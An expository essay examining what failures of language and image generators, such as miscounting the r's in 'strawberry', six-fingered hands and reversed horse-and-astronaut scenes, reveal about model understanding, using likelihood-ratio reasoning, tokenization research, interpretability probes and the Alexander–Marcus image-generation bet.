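# What the Failures of Generative AI Models Show About What They Understand

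## What a model's failure can and cannot show

A generative model is a computer system that learns patterns from a large collection of examples and produces new material of the same kind, such as text, images or program code. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text. They write essays and working software, but they also fail at tasks that a schoolchild would find easy. In 2024 the standard example was counting how many times the letter r occurs in the word "strawberry". *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) records that most models of the time answered 2 instead of 3.

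A capability gap occurs when a system fails a task but succeeds at others that seem as hard or harder. Whether such a gap shows a lack of understanding depends on what else could have caused the failure. Many people treat these gaps as evidence about what goes on inside the models. They reason that a system that cannot count three letters does not understand letters or counting, however well it writes about both. Critics have drawn the same kind of conclusion from pictures of six-fingered hands and from failures on puzzles that people find easy.

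Language models probably miscount the r's in "strawberry" because they do not receive letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into chunks called tokens, drawn from a fixed list, and replaces each with a number. A short common word is often a single token, while a longer word may be split into several. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) gives "str", "aw" and "berry" as one possible split of "strawberry". The model then receives three numbers, which do not show how the chunks are spelled. To count correctly, it must have learned from its training data that "str" contains one r and "berry" two. A person given three catalogue numbers and asked to count the r's in the product names would have much the same problem. Grzankowski and colleagues liken the failure to a limit of perception rather than of thought.

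A small change in procedure supports them. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* reports that ChatGPT, on GPT-4 or GPT-4o, answered 3 when the user first asked it to list the letters of the word in order and then asked how many r's the list contained. The list turns each letter into a separate item of text, so the model can count units that it does receive.

### Understanding, competence and performance

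"Understanding" here means a grasp of how things in a domain depend on one another. Someone who understands counting can say that adding an r to a word raises the number of r's by one and doesn't change the number of b's. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what this grasp consists of. Some treat it as a reliable ability to get the right answers across the whole range of cases, including new ones. Others treat it as an inner structure, and right answers as only evidence of it. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, give the example of a system that answers addition problems from a giant table of memorised sums. It might seem to understand addition until someone gave it a sum outside the table. On the inner-structure account, it never understood addition, whatever its score.

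The inner structure people most often have in mind is a world model, an internal representation of a domain's states and rules that the system uses to produce its outputs. On this account, a bad output is only indirect evidence that a system lacks understanding, because the system could have an accurate internal map of a city and still produce bad routes.

Linguists have made a similar distinction since 1965, when Noam Chomsky separated a speaker's competence, an idealised knowledge of a language's grammar, from performance, the use of that knowledge in actual talk. Millière explains in *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) that memory limits, distraction and slips of the tongue affect performance but not competence. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should respect the same distinction. Millière and Rathkopf define both terms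 in relation to a test, to avoid the word "knowledge", which some would refuse to apply to a machine. Performance is how well a system's behaviour meets the test's standard of success, and competence is what the system's internal resources would let it do under ideal conditions.

A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and a student who knows the material can panic and perform badly. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who test language models look almost exclusively for good scores without competence, and are slow to suspect that a competent model has scored badly.

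The distinction may not carry over to machines. Millière points out that many human failures have temporary causes, such as tiredness, so a psychologist can test the same person again after a rest. A language model does not get tired. If it fails because of how its parts work together, it will probably fail again when retested, and researchers have to decide whether those parts belong to the competence being tested or interfere with it. Millière suggests that the nearest equivalent in a model is a case in which one internal process computes the right result and another overrides it. He also warns against the double standard of dismissing people's mistakes as slips while treating a model's mistakes as evidence that it lacks competence.

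### The inference in odds form

Grzankowski and colleagues set out the argument from failure in steps. If a model has some capacity, it should perform robustly across the tasks for which that capacity suffices. There is a task of this type at which the model fails. So confidence that the model has the capacity should go down. The conclusion is modest, and it leaves open how far down. Probability theory supplies the amount:

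posterior odds that understanding is absent = prior odds × P(failure | absent) / P(failure | present)

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1. The prior odds are those a person would give before the test, and the posterior odds are those they should give after it. P(failure | absent) is the probability that the model fails if it lacks understanding, and P(failure | present) is the probability that it fails if it has understanding. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second, which is how many times as probable the failure is if understanding is absent as if it is present.

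Suppose, using invented figures, that a model that doesn't understand counting would fail the strawberry question with probability 0.9, and that one that does would still fail with probability 0.6 because it processes text as tokens rather than individual letters. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Someone who starts from even odds ends at 1.5 to 1, so the failure raises their probability that the model doesn't understand counting from 50% to 60%.

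Now suppose that the tester removes the token problem, for instance by putting spaces between the letters, and that a model with a grasp of counting would then fail with probability 0.1. If the model fails this version, the ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9, and the same even odds become 9 to 1, a 90% probability that the model lacks that grasp. The model gives a wrong number in both cases, but a competent model would be less likely to do so in the spaced version. If the model succeeds at the spaced version, the ratio is 0.1/0.9, and the probability that it lacks the grasp drops to 10%.

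Critics tend to argue that a system without understanding would make exactly this mistake, which concerns only the top of the fraction. They may well be right, but the mistake is still weak evidence if competent systems make it about as often, because the ratio is then close to 1. The conclusion also depends on the prior. Someone who initially saw only a 20% chance that the grasp was absent would move to 27% after the uncontrolled failure and to 69% after the controlled one. A good control therefore does more than a poor one to bring people with different priors closer to agreement.

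Repeating a test is a bad substitute for a control. Suppose the tester asks about the letters of ten different words and the model gets all ten wrong. Ten factors of 1.5 multiply to about 58, which would make an undecided person 98% sure that the model lacks the capacity. But multiplying them is valid only if the ten outcomes are independent given whether the model understands. Tokens break that condition, because if they cause a competent model to fail on "strawberry", they will probably cause it to fail on "raspberry" as well. In the extreme case, one common cause decides all ten outcomes. A competent model then fails all ten with probability 0.6 and a model without the capacity fails all ten with probability 0.9, so the ratio for the whole series is still 1.5. The probability that the model lacks the capacity is therefore 60%, the same as after one failure.

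### How much tokens explain

The 0.6 above is made up. The true figure depends on whether tokens cause the miscounts, and researchers who have studied this disagree.

*Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) uses a thought experiment to argue that tokenization can cause counting errors. A model that counts perfectly but has no information about how many r's are in the token "str" would miscount the r's in "strawberry" from the first token, and no skill at counting would fix the error. The best measurements supporting this explanation come from *SyntaxBench*, in which Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) gave eight openly available models a set of character-level tasks. When the models answered directly, their accuracy at stating the length of English words fell from 97.7% for single-token words to 46.2% for words of six tokens or more. Longer words also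 tend to need more tokens, so length may account for part of the drop. A second comparison controls for length by pairing the English words with random strings of the same length, which tokenizers cut into smaller pieces (about 1.9 characters per token, against 3.2 for English). Across all the tasks, the two kinds of input gave significantly different results in 25 comparisons, and the models did better on the random strings in 23 of them. This fits the explanation that the models have trouble with letters hidden inside large tokens better than the explanation that they have trouble with unfamiliar material.

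*Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) gives a short proof that reading text as tokens does not make it impossible for a model to count the r's in a word. The number of r's in a word is the sum of the r's in its tokens. For "strawberry", that is 1 for "str", 0 for "aw" and 2 for "berry". Because the list of tokens is finite, a model could in principle store the count of every letter in every token and add up the counts, so tokens alone do not explain a model's failure to do this.

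*Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) goes further and attributes most of the failure to counting. The errors in its tests were concentrated on letters that occur more than once in a word, and the paper concludes that tokenization plays no fundamental part. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because one of the paper's own explanations for the pattern is that a model may lack the information that "berry" has two r's, which would be a tokenization problem.

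Models can miscount even when tokenization is not the cause. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five small models to count the word "apple" in a list of ten, after checking that every word in the list formed exactly one token, and three of the five failed. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), every model counted random strings in a list more accurately than ordinary words, although the strings need about four times as many tokens. This result rules out the simple rule that more tokens mean more errors, but tokens may still contribute to errors, because random strings are also easier to tell apart.

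Tokens are one of several causes of miscounting, so a test that removes them leaves other causes in place. If the counting itself is at fault, a failure to count is evidence about the model's counting, but how badly this reflects on the model depends on the kind of fault.

### Three kinds of auxiliary factor

An auxiliary factor is something other than the tested capacity that can make a system fail. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that failing a test of some competence always means lacking that competence. They sort the auxiliary factors this assumption ignores into task demands, limits on computation during the test, and interference between mechanisms.

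Task demands are challenges that come with the format of a test. Developmental psychologists know them well, since a young child may fail a test just because the question was confusing. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, applied the idea to language models. In one experiment, they tested each model's grammar in two ways, using pairs of sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the first, they asked the model which sentence was more grammatically correct and had it reply with 1 or 2. In the second, they checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. This required no question, because a language model is trained to predict the next word and so assigns a probability to any string of words.

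Both methods are supposed to measure sensitivity to grammar, but reading off probabilities generally gave better results. The question in words also requires the model to interpret an instruction, compare two numbered items and produce a label. Hu and Frank compared the methods on 13 models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The gap between the methods shrank as models grew, though this trend was only just statistically significant for grammar (p = 0.046) and was not significant for a set of trick questions in which the intuitive answer is wrong. In two of the model families, Pythia and OLMo, scores on the question in words hardly rose above the 50% expected from guessing, so a tester using only this method might have concluded that these models could not tell good grammar from bad.

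Hu and Frank lowered the test's demands, which they argue is different from merely making it easier. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, but it still tests only arithmetic. Turning the sums into word problems leaves the arithmetic unchanged but adds a demand for reading comprehension.

A comparison between people and models can be unfair if the test demands more of one than the other. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a 2022 study by Lakretz and colleagues that used nested sentences, in which a verb has to agree with a noun several clauses away. In "The keys that the man near the doors holds are old", "are" has to agree with "keys". People outperformed language models on the hardest of these constructions. In 2023, Lampinen noted that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When he added a few worked examples to the prompt, meant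 to match what the people had been given, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than any the people had seen. The examples may have taught the models something rather than just shown them what the task was, but the same is true of the training the people received, so this objection doesn't make the original comparison fair.

Limits on computation are the second source of misleading failures. A language model produces its answer one token at a time and can do only a limited amount of computation before each one. Theoretical results show that models of the current type cannot solve many step-by-step problems if they have to answer at once. When a model writes out intermediate steps first, which is called chain of thought, it uses each step as input for the next and does more computation in total. OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model built to work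 this way, answered the strawberry question correctly after about 22 seconds.

The extra computation doesn't have to be written out in words. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeatedly refine its internal state before it produces any output. In one test item, someone makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and has to buy larger jars because the ___ "were too big". After a few rounds the model favoured "jars", and after more rounds it favoured "glow sticks", the correct answer. The question and the model's training had not changed. More computation doesn't always help, however. Qwen3.6-27B, one of the models that Larni and colleagues tested, recognised palindromes with 95.2% accuracy when it answered directly and 88.6% when it wrote out its reasoning first.

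Interference is the factor most relevant to counting. A network can contain a mechanism that solves a problem and another process that interferes with it. The clearest demonstrations come from small networks that learn clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. Such a network can learn a general method for these sums but still get new ones wrong because of answers it memorised earlier. Further training removes this interference.

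Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, looked for something similar in letter counting. They asked models from three families how many times a letter occurs in a word. The right answer was equally often 1, 2 or 3, and the models' accuracy was close to the 33% expected from random guessing. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that try to recover information from a network's internal activity. In most layers, the probes recovered the correct count more than 80% of the time for words not used to train them, and also when the model went on to give a wrong answer. The last layers then suppressed the correct count in favour of a stock reply, which in Qwen2.5-3B was always "1".

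Venkatesh reports a similar result with the lists of apples. In Llama-3.2-1B, a probe recovered the correct count almost perfectly, but a single block near the output replaced it with "8". Disabling that block changed the wrong answer. In two of the three failing models, adding commas between the words was enough to restore the correct answer.

Both results need caution. A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it, which is why van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), rank evidence from interventions on a network above evidence from probes. In Venkatesh's lists, the count rises with prompt length, so his probes may partly have detected length. Datta and colleagues found that the count was harder to recover where the model produces its answer, so some of the information is lost before then, as well as suppressed.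 None of these models had more than 9 billion parameters, which is small by present standards. Still, if the findings hold, the models' miscounts are a poor guide to what they compute.

### Showing presence and showing absence

It seems to follow that success with a good prompt can show that a model has a capacity, but failure cannot show that the model lacks it. To have a capacity is to be able to do something under some suitable conditions. One real success proves that such conditions exist, while a failure rules out only the conditions of that test, and there is always another prompt to try. We often judge people by the same rule. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. The Ark was Noah's, but nobody infers from this mistake that they cannot tell the two men apart.

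A success proves that a model has an ability only if nothing else could have produced it. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that by November 2025 the leading chatbots could correctly say how many r's are in "strawberry", but still made errors on small variations, such as a misspelling with an additional r or an invented word. The paper also presents signs that developers had trained recent models on the original question. Its examples are a handful of screenshots chosen because the models failed, so they cannot show how common the errors were. They do show why a correct "3" is weak evidence of counting, since a model that had memorised the answer would produce it too. That possibility shrinks the likelihood ratio for a success, just as an innocent explanation does for a failure. Millière and Rathkopf write that successes and failures alike "offer only defeasible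 evidence", meaning evidence that further facts can overturn.

Failures that cannot prove that a capacity is absent can still make its absence likely if the tests differ in the ways that matter. Take the weak ratio of 1.5 again, and suppose that five tests each have a different weakness, so that no common cause links the failures. One leaves the token problem in place, another has an awkward answer format, another gives the model no room for intermediate steps, and so on. If the model fails all five, the ratios multiply to about 7.6, and someone who began undecided should be 88% confident that the capacity is missing. Fair conditions raise the figure further, because each failure then has fewer explanations besides a missing capacity. Grzankowski and colleagues, who defend the models against hasty conclusions, accept that a sufficiently catastrophic pattern of errors could be strong evidence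 against a capacity. If a defender explained every such pattern by proposing another possible auxiliary factor, critics could say that these factors are excuses.

Even varied failures can share a single cause, though. The hardest task that Larni and colleagues set was to copy out the characters between two given positions in a text of several hundred words. They varied the model, the number of worked examples and, where they could, whether the model reasoned before it answered. With four examples, the best model scored 6.75%. But every model received its text in tokens, which may have contributed to all of these failures. This can be tested by changing how the tokenizer splits the text, as *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* did by reformatting the strings. A near-zero score on a version of the copying task with every character separated would be much stronger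 evidence than the original result.

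## Malformed hands and swapped objects in generated images

An image generator turns a written description into a picture. The generators that appeared in 2022, such as OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, could make pictures that passed for photographs, yet they often put six fingers on a hand. In 2023 the photography news site PetaPixel asked DALL-E and Stable Diffusion for two clasped hands, and neither produced a convincing pair. The generators also gave properties to the wrong objects. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, they could put the lipstick on the astronaut instead of the fox.

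Malformed hands and swapped objects are different kinds of mistake, though critics took both as signs that the generators did not understand what they were drawing. A six-fingered hand is badly drawn whatever the prompt was, while a picture with the lipstick on the wrong face may be well drawn and only fail to match its prompt.

### The horse and the astronaut

Within weeks of DALL-E 2's release in April 2022, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022), in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, gave it fourteen prompts and looked at ten images for each. Five prompts produced at least one image that fully fitted the description, but no prompt produced ten. That October, Leivada, Murphy and Marcus (2022), in *DALL-E 2 Fails to Reliably Capture Common Syntactic Processes*, reported similar problems with eight features of grammar, including word order and negation.

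The best-known example involved a different generator, Imagen, which Google announced in May 2022 with a claim of deep language understanding. An astronaut riding a horse had become the symbol of the new technology. The cognitive psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of neural networks, pointed out that when the prompt asked for a horse riding an astronaut, all four attempts he had seen were wrong.

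In *Horse rides astronaut*, Marcus (2022) reviews other researchers' excuses for Imagen's failure to draw a horse riding an astronaut. One joked that Imagen had the wrong training set. Another suggested that it had enough common sense to reject the request, and a third that it had learned how things are usually arranged. Then Behnam Neyshabur, a Google scientist, got the right picture by asking for a horse riding "on shoulders of" an astronaut. Marcus thought this refuted all the excuses. Since Imagen could draw the scene, he concluded that the fault lay in the link between language and image, and that Imagen had not understood the original sentence. He added that its success at drawing an astronaut riding a horse was now suspect too, since a system could get that right by picking out keywords and arranging them in the usual way.

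The new wording shows that Imagen could draw the scene, but I don't think it rules out the explanation based on usual arrangements. In "a horse riding an astronaut", only the word order indicates who is on top. "On shoulders of" adds a second clue, as Neyshabur pointed out. A system that weighs the prompt against how things are usually arranged could get the first sentence wrong and the second right, much as people who know that Noah built the Ark still answer the question about Moses. A keyword matcher could produce the same two results, so they do little to show which account is right.

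Marcus acknowledged that he was working from pictures he had found, because Google had not let him try Imagen. In *It's like déjà vu all over again*, he describes later repeating the test on newer generators, where it again took a long series of rewordings to get the picture.

By then, a better-controlled test called Winoground existed. It uses paired images and captions in which both captions contain the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A system that always favours the more usual arrangement gets one caption right and the other wrong, so it cannot score well by relying on expectations alone. Marcus (2022), in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*, reports that people scored about 90% and that no model did much better than chance. However, the models tested match images to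 captions and do not generate images.

Marcus later extended the complaint from sentences to whole scenes. With help from his followers, he found ten errors in a single Midjourney picture of an old man and a unicorn. The unicorn's horn runs through the man's head, but he isn't bleeding and his mood seems unaffected. His right arm is too long and passes through the animal. His hands don't match, the left one has six fingers, and hair grows out of his sleeve. The unicorn's ear is oddly twisted, the light comes from two directions, and the picture looks little like a Michelangelo, as the prompt requested. Marcus concluded that these systems can make neighbouring pixels coherent but cannot align their output with "a global comprehension of the world".

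The six fingers fit this diagnosis well. Each finger looks right next to its neighbour, and the extra one is noticeable only when you count the whole hand. But the picture was chosen because it was bad, and its ten errors are not ten independent pieces of evidence, for the same reason that ten miscounted words are not. One of the ten may not be an error, since a reader pointed out that Renaissance painters sometimes lit a scene from two sides.

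### A bet on five prompts

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that a slightly better language model would probably solve most of the mix-ups. A commenter called Vitor replied that the failures came from the lack of "an actual internal world model", and the two bet $100 on it.

Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, gives the terms. On 1 June 2025 the best available generator would draw ten images for each of five prompts, and Alexander would win if at least one image was correct in every particular on three of the five. The prompts asked for:

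- a library scene in stained glass, showing a woman and, perched on her shoulder, a raven that has a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a child riding a llama through a desert, with a bell on the llama's tail
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

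DALL-E 2 failed all five tests of compositionality, the ability to build the meaning of a whole from its parts and how they are arranged.

Three months later, Alexander's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* claimed victory because Imagen had passed the cat, llama and basketball prompts. Imagen was not allowed to draw people, so Alexander had replaced them with robots. This may have made the cat prompt easier, since men in top hats are common in pictures and robots in top hats are not. Surge AI, a company that employs people to evaluate AI output, had ten raters judge the images. Only the cat clearly passed, and Alexander withdrew his claim. The raters split evenly on the llama, whose bell looked to some like a globe on its rump, and none of them thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer.

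Marcus objected that the test was far too lenient, and some arithmetic bears him out. Suppose that a generator gets each scene right one time in ten, and that its attempts are independent. The chance of at least one correct image in ten is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

and the chance of passing at least three prompts out of five is then about 77%. A generator that got nine images in ten wrong would probably have won the bet. The raters' later results show how much a pass could hide. In January 2024, Edwin Chen (2024), in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, reported that DALL-E 3 had passed two prompts, the cat with nine good images out of ten and the farmer with only two. Midjourney did not produce one acceptable image in fifty.

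Google's Imagen 3 came close to winning the bet for Alexander in late 2024. He scored it at three out of five, and a reader's post, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, scored it at four. On 1 June 2025 GPT-4o passed all five, and the agreed judge, the pseudonymous writer Gwern, ruled that Alexander had won. According to Alexander, GPT-4o drew every scene correctly on the first try, which is much more than the terms required. Luck is a poor explanation for this, because a generator that drew each scene correctly one time in ten would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing it, and one that was right half the time would have about a 3% chance.

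GPT-4o's success on the bet's prompts may reflect memorisation. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded the bet but denied that GPT-4o had mastered compositionality. The prompts had been public for three years, and developers can fix any known prompt with extra training data without giving the model a general ability. Marcus used a new prompt to request five characters in a row on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear. GPT-4o failed all four times. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

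Publicity does not explain every result, though. In June 2025, Marcus reported in *Image generation* that Imagen 4 failed four times out of four on the most widely discussed prompt, a horse riding an astronaut. GPT-4o, however, succeeded when he asked for a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. His stage prompt was new, but it was also harder than the five in the bet, with more characters and an abnormality in most of them. Alexander found the same limit with his own prompt, which had a fox in lipstick holding a basketball and reading a newspaper, with a raven on its shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. He compared GPT-4o to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once. To tell whether the models fail because a prompt is new or because it has too many details, someone would have to test many new prompts about as complicated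 as the original five.

By 2026 generators could draw reversed scenes. In April the programmer Simon Willison (2026) posted a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut who rides a pelican on a bicycle. The astronaut has unexplained prehensile toes. One picture doesn't show how often generators succeed, but there is some broader evidence. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) used text-to-image models to make 300 abnormal scenes for a test, *CDH-Bench*, including mice hunting cats and hands with six fingers. To counteract what they call the generator's commonsense bias, their prompts gave exact counts, listed parts from left to right and spelled out who was where. People then checked the pictures. The generators could draw such scenes, but the researchers still expected a bias towards the usual arrangement, which for hands now means five fingers.

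### Why hands were hard

In the 2023 coverage of malformed hands, a spokesperson for Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, blamed the training pictures, in which hands are smaller and less visible than faces. This fits the wider argument that models fail where their training data are sparse. Amelia Winger-Bearskin, a professor of AI and the arts, pointed out that hands in pictures are usually holding something. If a sleeve covers half of a thumb, a system that learns only from pictures may learn that some thumbs are half as long. The computer scientist Peter Bentley said that the generators had the general idea of palm, fingers and nails but no grasp of the whole three-dimensional object. Only his explanation is mainly about understanding, although hidden thumbs in the training pictures could be why the generators lack that grasp.

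A forum discussion, *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, adds two more possible explanations. Hands take up a huge variety of poses, and viewers judge them severely. A generated landscape might contain equally bad mistakes, such as a branch growing at an impossible angle, but few people would notice them.

Faces help test the last of these explanations, that people judge hands severely. People are at least as alert to faces as to hands, so if severe judgment were the main problem, faces should have looked wrong too. But neural image generators produced convincing faces early on. One participant explains this by the regularity of faces, which have two eyes, a nose and a mouth and are usually upright, while almost nothing about a hand in a picture is fixed. The same participant recalls training two older generators only on cropped pictures of hands, and the hands still came out flawed.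 The hands were large in these pictures and appeared in every one, which suggests that small size and scarce examples don't fully explain the flaws and that variety of pose is the most likely cause. However, this is a recollection without figures, and the generators were weak by later standards.

Human artists also find hands difficult, but they learn to get the number of fingers right before they can paint a landscape as well as Stable Diffusion could. The six-fingered hand was therefore a real capability gap rather than an ordinary beginner's mistake.

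The discussion also distinguishes drawing a plausible hand from drawing the hand a sentence describes. A generator might be able to draw hands in many positions and still draw the wrong one because its language component is weak or the description is too long. One participant complained that DALL-E 3, asked for a raised index finger, kept drawing a raised middle finger. Such a hand may still be anatomically perfect. More photographs of hands would help a generator draw plausible hands but do little to help it follow a description, which is the task Imagen failed with its horse.

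### Counting the fingers

The forum poster noted in a later comment that generated hands had improved a lot, but that leading models still could not count the fingers in an existing picture. The picture showed eight fingers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all from early 2025, answered ten, and GPT-4o answered twelve. Two hands normally have ten fingers, so the first three models may have given the usual number instead of counting, but that would not explain GPT-4o's answer.

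*CDH-Bench* tests this more systematically. It pairs each abnormal picture with a normal one that matches it as closely as possible in everything else, and shows the models one picture at a time. Chen and colleagues tested eight models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and found that even strong ones often answered as if the abnormal picture were normal. They mention counting body parts as a particular weakness, so models were still making this kind of error in the spring of 2026.

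Chen and colleagues argue that a model which is right about a normal picture and wrong about an altered version of it has let expectation override what it sees. That doesn't quite follow for counting, because a model that never counts and says "five" whenever it sees a hand would produce the same pattern. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, looked for the cause of this mistake inside Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. When the model saw six fingers, the visual concept of a hand activated "five", and the model used no counting procedure. Their method replaces parts of the network with an approximation that people can interpret, and human experts drew up the final circuit, so the result is suggestive for this model and little evidence about much larger ones.

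Some models can count other things well. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) tested nine models on photographs, and two Gemini models scored near the maximum when there were few objects. Having models mark each object as they counted it gave a statistically reliable gain for small counts in only one model, Qwen3-VL-32B, which rose from 65.6% to 78.9%. *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025) found that models struggled when a picture mixed several types of object. But six is a small number, so a model that can count six cups but not six fingers probably has a problem with its expectations about hands.

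### What a repair shows

When a later model succeeds where an earlier one failed, it may have gained an understanding that the earlier one lacked, or the failure may never have depended on understanding. Related tasks can help distinguish these explanations. A model that has learned what a hand is should also get better at tasks such as counting fingers and noticing that a hand is abnormal. If the improvement came from training on better pictures of hands, or from a separate program that repaints them afterwards (a common fix for Stable Diffusion), it could be limited to drawing.

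The evidence on hands favours the second reading. Drawing improved while finger counting lagged behind, so a model can apparently draw good hands without much grasp of how many fingers they have. This lowers the numerator of the likelihood ratio from the first section, because a system without that grasp need not fail at drawing. Marcus could be right that models lacked the grasp in 2022 and still lack it, but the six-fingered drawings would still have been weak evidence for his claim. However, the part of a system that draws pictures may share little with the part that reads them, in which case a miscount is weak evidence about what the drawing part has learned.

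The results on the mixed-up prompts look more like models acquiring an ability. Scores on the five prompts rose step by step over three years, and models also improved on at least some unpublished prompts. Alexander thinks models move from shallow patterns to deeper ones, and that understanding is just the name people give to the deepest ones. Marcus sees the improvement as a series of patches. His prediction for the end of 2027 is a fair test of his view only if the new prompts are no more complicated than ones models already handle.

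### People and bicycles

People also fail to draw things they see every day. In *The science of cycology* (2006), the psychologist Rebecca Lawson gave people an incomplete sketch of a bicycle and asked them to add the missing parts of the frame, the pedals and the chain. The first group had 81 people, most of whom rarely or never cycled, and 44% of them made at least one error that would have kept the bicycle from working properly. Many drew the chain around both wheels, and some joined the wheels with a rigid frame, which would make steering impossible.

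Lawson then tested explanations other than ignorance. Poor drawing skills could not explain the errors, because 40% of people also made a mistake when they only had to pick the right bicycle out of four. Misunderstanding the purpose of the task could not explain them either, because 60% of a second group made drawing errors even though she had told them in advance that she cared about how a bicycle works, not about wobbly lines. The task itself was not too hard, since the error rate was 9% among keen cyclists and 16% among non-experts who had a real bicycle in front of them.

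Lawson concluded that most people's understanding of how a bicycle works is "sketchy and shallow". Had she found that people understand bicycles well but cannot draw them, her result would have helped defenders of image generators. She first ruled out other explanations for the errors, and she limited her conclusion to knowledge of how bicycles work. Almost all of the people who rarely cycled had learned to ride, and she treats riding as a separate kind of knowledge. By the same standard, a model that draws hands with six fingers and also miscounts the fingers in a clear picture probably has a shallow grasp of hands, but these errors don't show how well it understands anything else.

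## Rare scenes and the argument from long-tail data

When Analytics India Magazine asked DALL-E 3 for an analog clock showing 6:30, both pictures showed 10:10. Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Ideogram 2.0 often did the same. The likely cause is the training pictures, because photographers set watches to 10:10 for looks. Popular Science's *Why does AI suck at making clocks?* suggests doing an image search for "watch" to see how common that time is.

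Similarly, users who asked for a wine glass full to the brim got one about half full, which is how restaurants serve wine and photographs show it. A post on OpenAI's user forum, *Why Can’t ChatGPT*, calls this a template effect and recommends asking for a mug instead, since people fill mugs to the top.

The image model that OpenAI released in March 2025 could draw a full glass of wine. A blog post from that month, *i asked chatgpt for full glass of wine* (2025), suggests that either the model had extrapolated from other pictures or someone at OpenAI had given it many pictures of brimming wine glasses. It proposes a clock set to a particular time as the next challenge. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025) found a wider improvement. ChatGPT had three chances at each prompt and was told what it had got wrong after each miss.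 It failed 11 of the prompts in November 2024 and did far better, though not perfectly, by July 2025.

No one seems to have published how often the image generators of late 2026 draw a clock or a full wine glass correctly. They can draw a horse riding an astronaut, so they can probably draw both. But they still have trouble with rare scenes in general, as a 2026 test of tools in unusual roles shows.

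### The argument in two forms

Training data have a long tail, meaning very many kinds of case that each occur rarely. Clocks at 6:30 and brimming wine glasses are in the tail, and some of the trouble with hands may have the same cause. People draw opposite conclusions from failures of this type. One argument excuses the model:

1. The model fails at scenes that are rare in its training data and succeeds at similar scenes that are common.
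2. No learner can master a kind of scene without enough examples of it.
3. The training data contained too few examples of the rare scenes.
4. So the failure measures the data, and tells us little about the model's capacity to understand.

The other accuses it:

1. The model fails at scenes that are rare in its training data and succeeds at similar scenes that are common.
2. Whoever grasps a rule can apply it to a new instance without having seen examples of that instance.
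3. The rare scenes follow the same rules as the common ones.
4. So the model has not grasped the rules, and it gets the common scenes right in some other way, such as by reproducing familiar patterns.

Marcus, a critic of the models, writes that understanding unusual phrases requires more than statistical matching. Critics and defenders agree that performance depends on how often something appears in the training data, but they disagree about how much data a model should need to understand it.

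Whether a learner needs examples of a rare scene depends on whether the scene follows a rule it should be able to learn from other scenes. Nobody can draw an okapi from its name alone, so even a clever learner needs examples of okapis. But someone who has seen mugs full of beer and glasses half full of wine shouldn't need a picture of a full wine glass, because liquid fills both vessels in the same way.

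This suggests a test. Suppose that accuracy on a kind of case follows

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of training examples of that kind)

and that the tester compares only cases that fall under one rule and are equally hard in other respects. If b is close to zero, the model handles rare instances about as well as common ones, and the accusation fails. If b is large, the model needs separate practice with each instance, which is what the accusation predicts. A related test adds a few pictures of brimming wine glasses to the training data. If the model then also draws brimming vases and jugs, it has learned something general from a few examples, and thin data were a good excuse. If it improves only at wine glasses, they were not.

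The argument from long-tail data has two weaknesses, whatever the experimental results. First, thin data can explain why a model never learned a rule, but the model still lacks that rule. The argument is then a defence of the method of building such models, not of the model that failed. Second, if failures on rare scenes reflect the training data, successes on common scenes may reflect it too, much as a correct letter count for "strawberry" may be memorised.

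### Counting the examples

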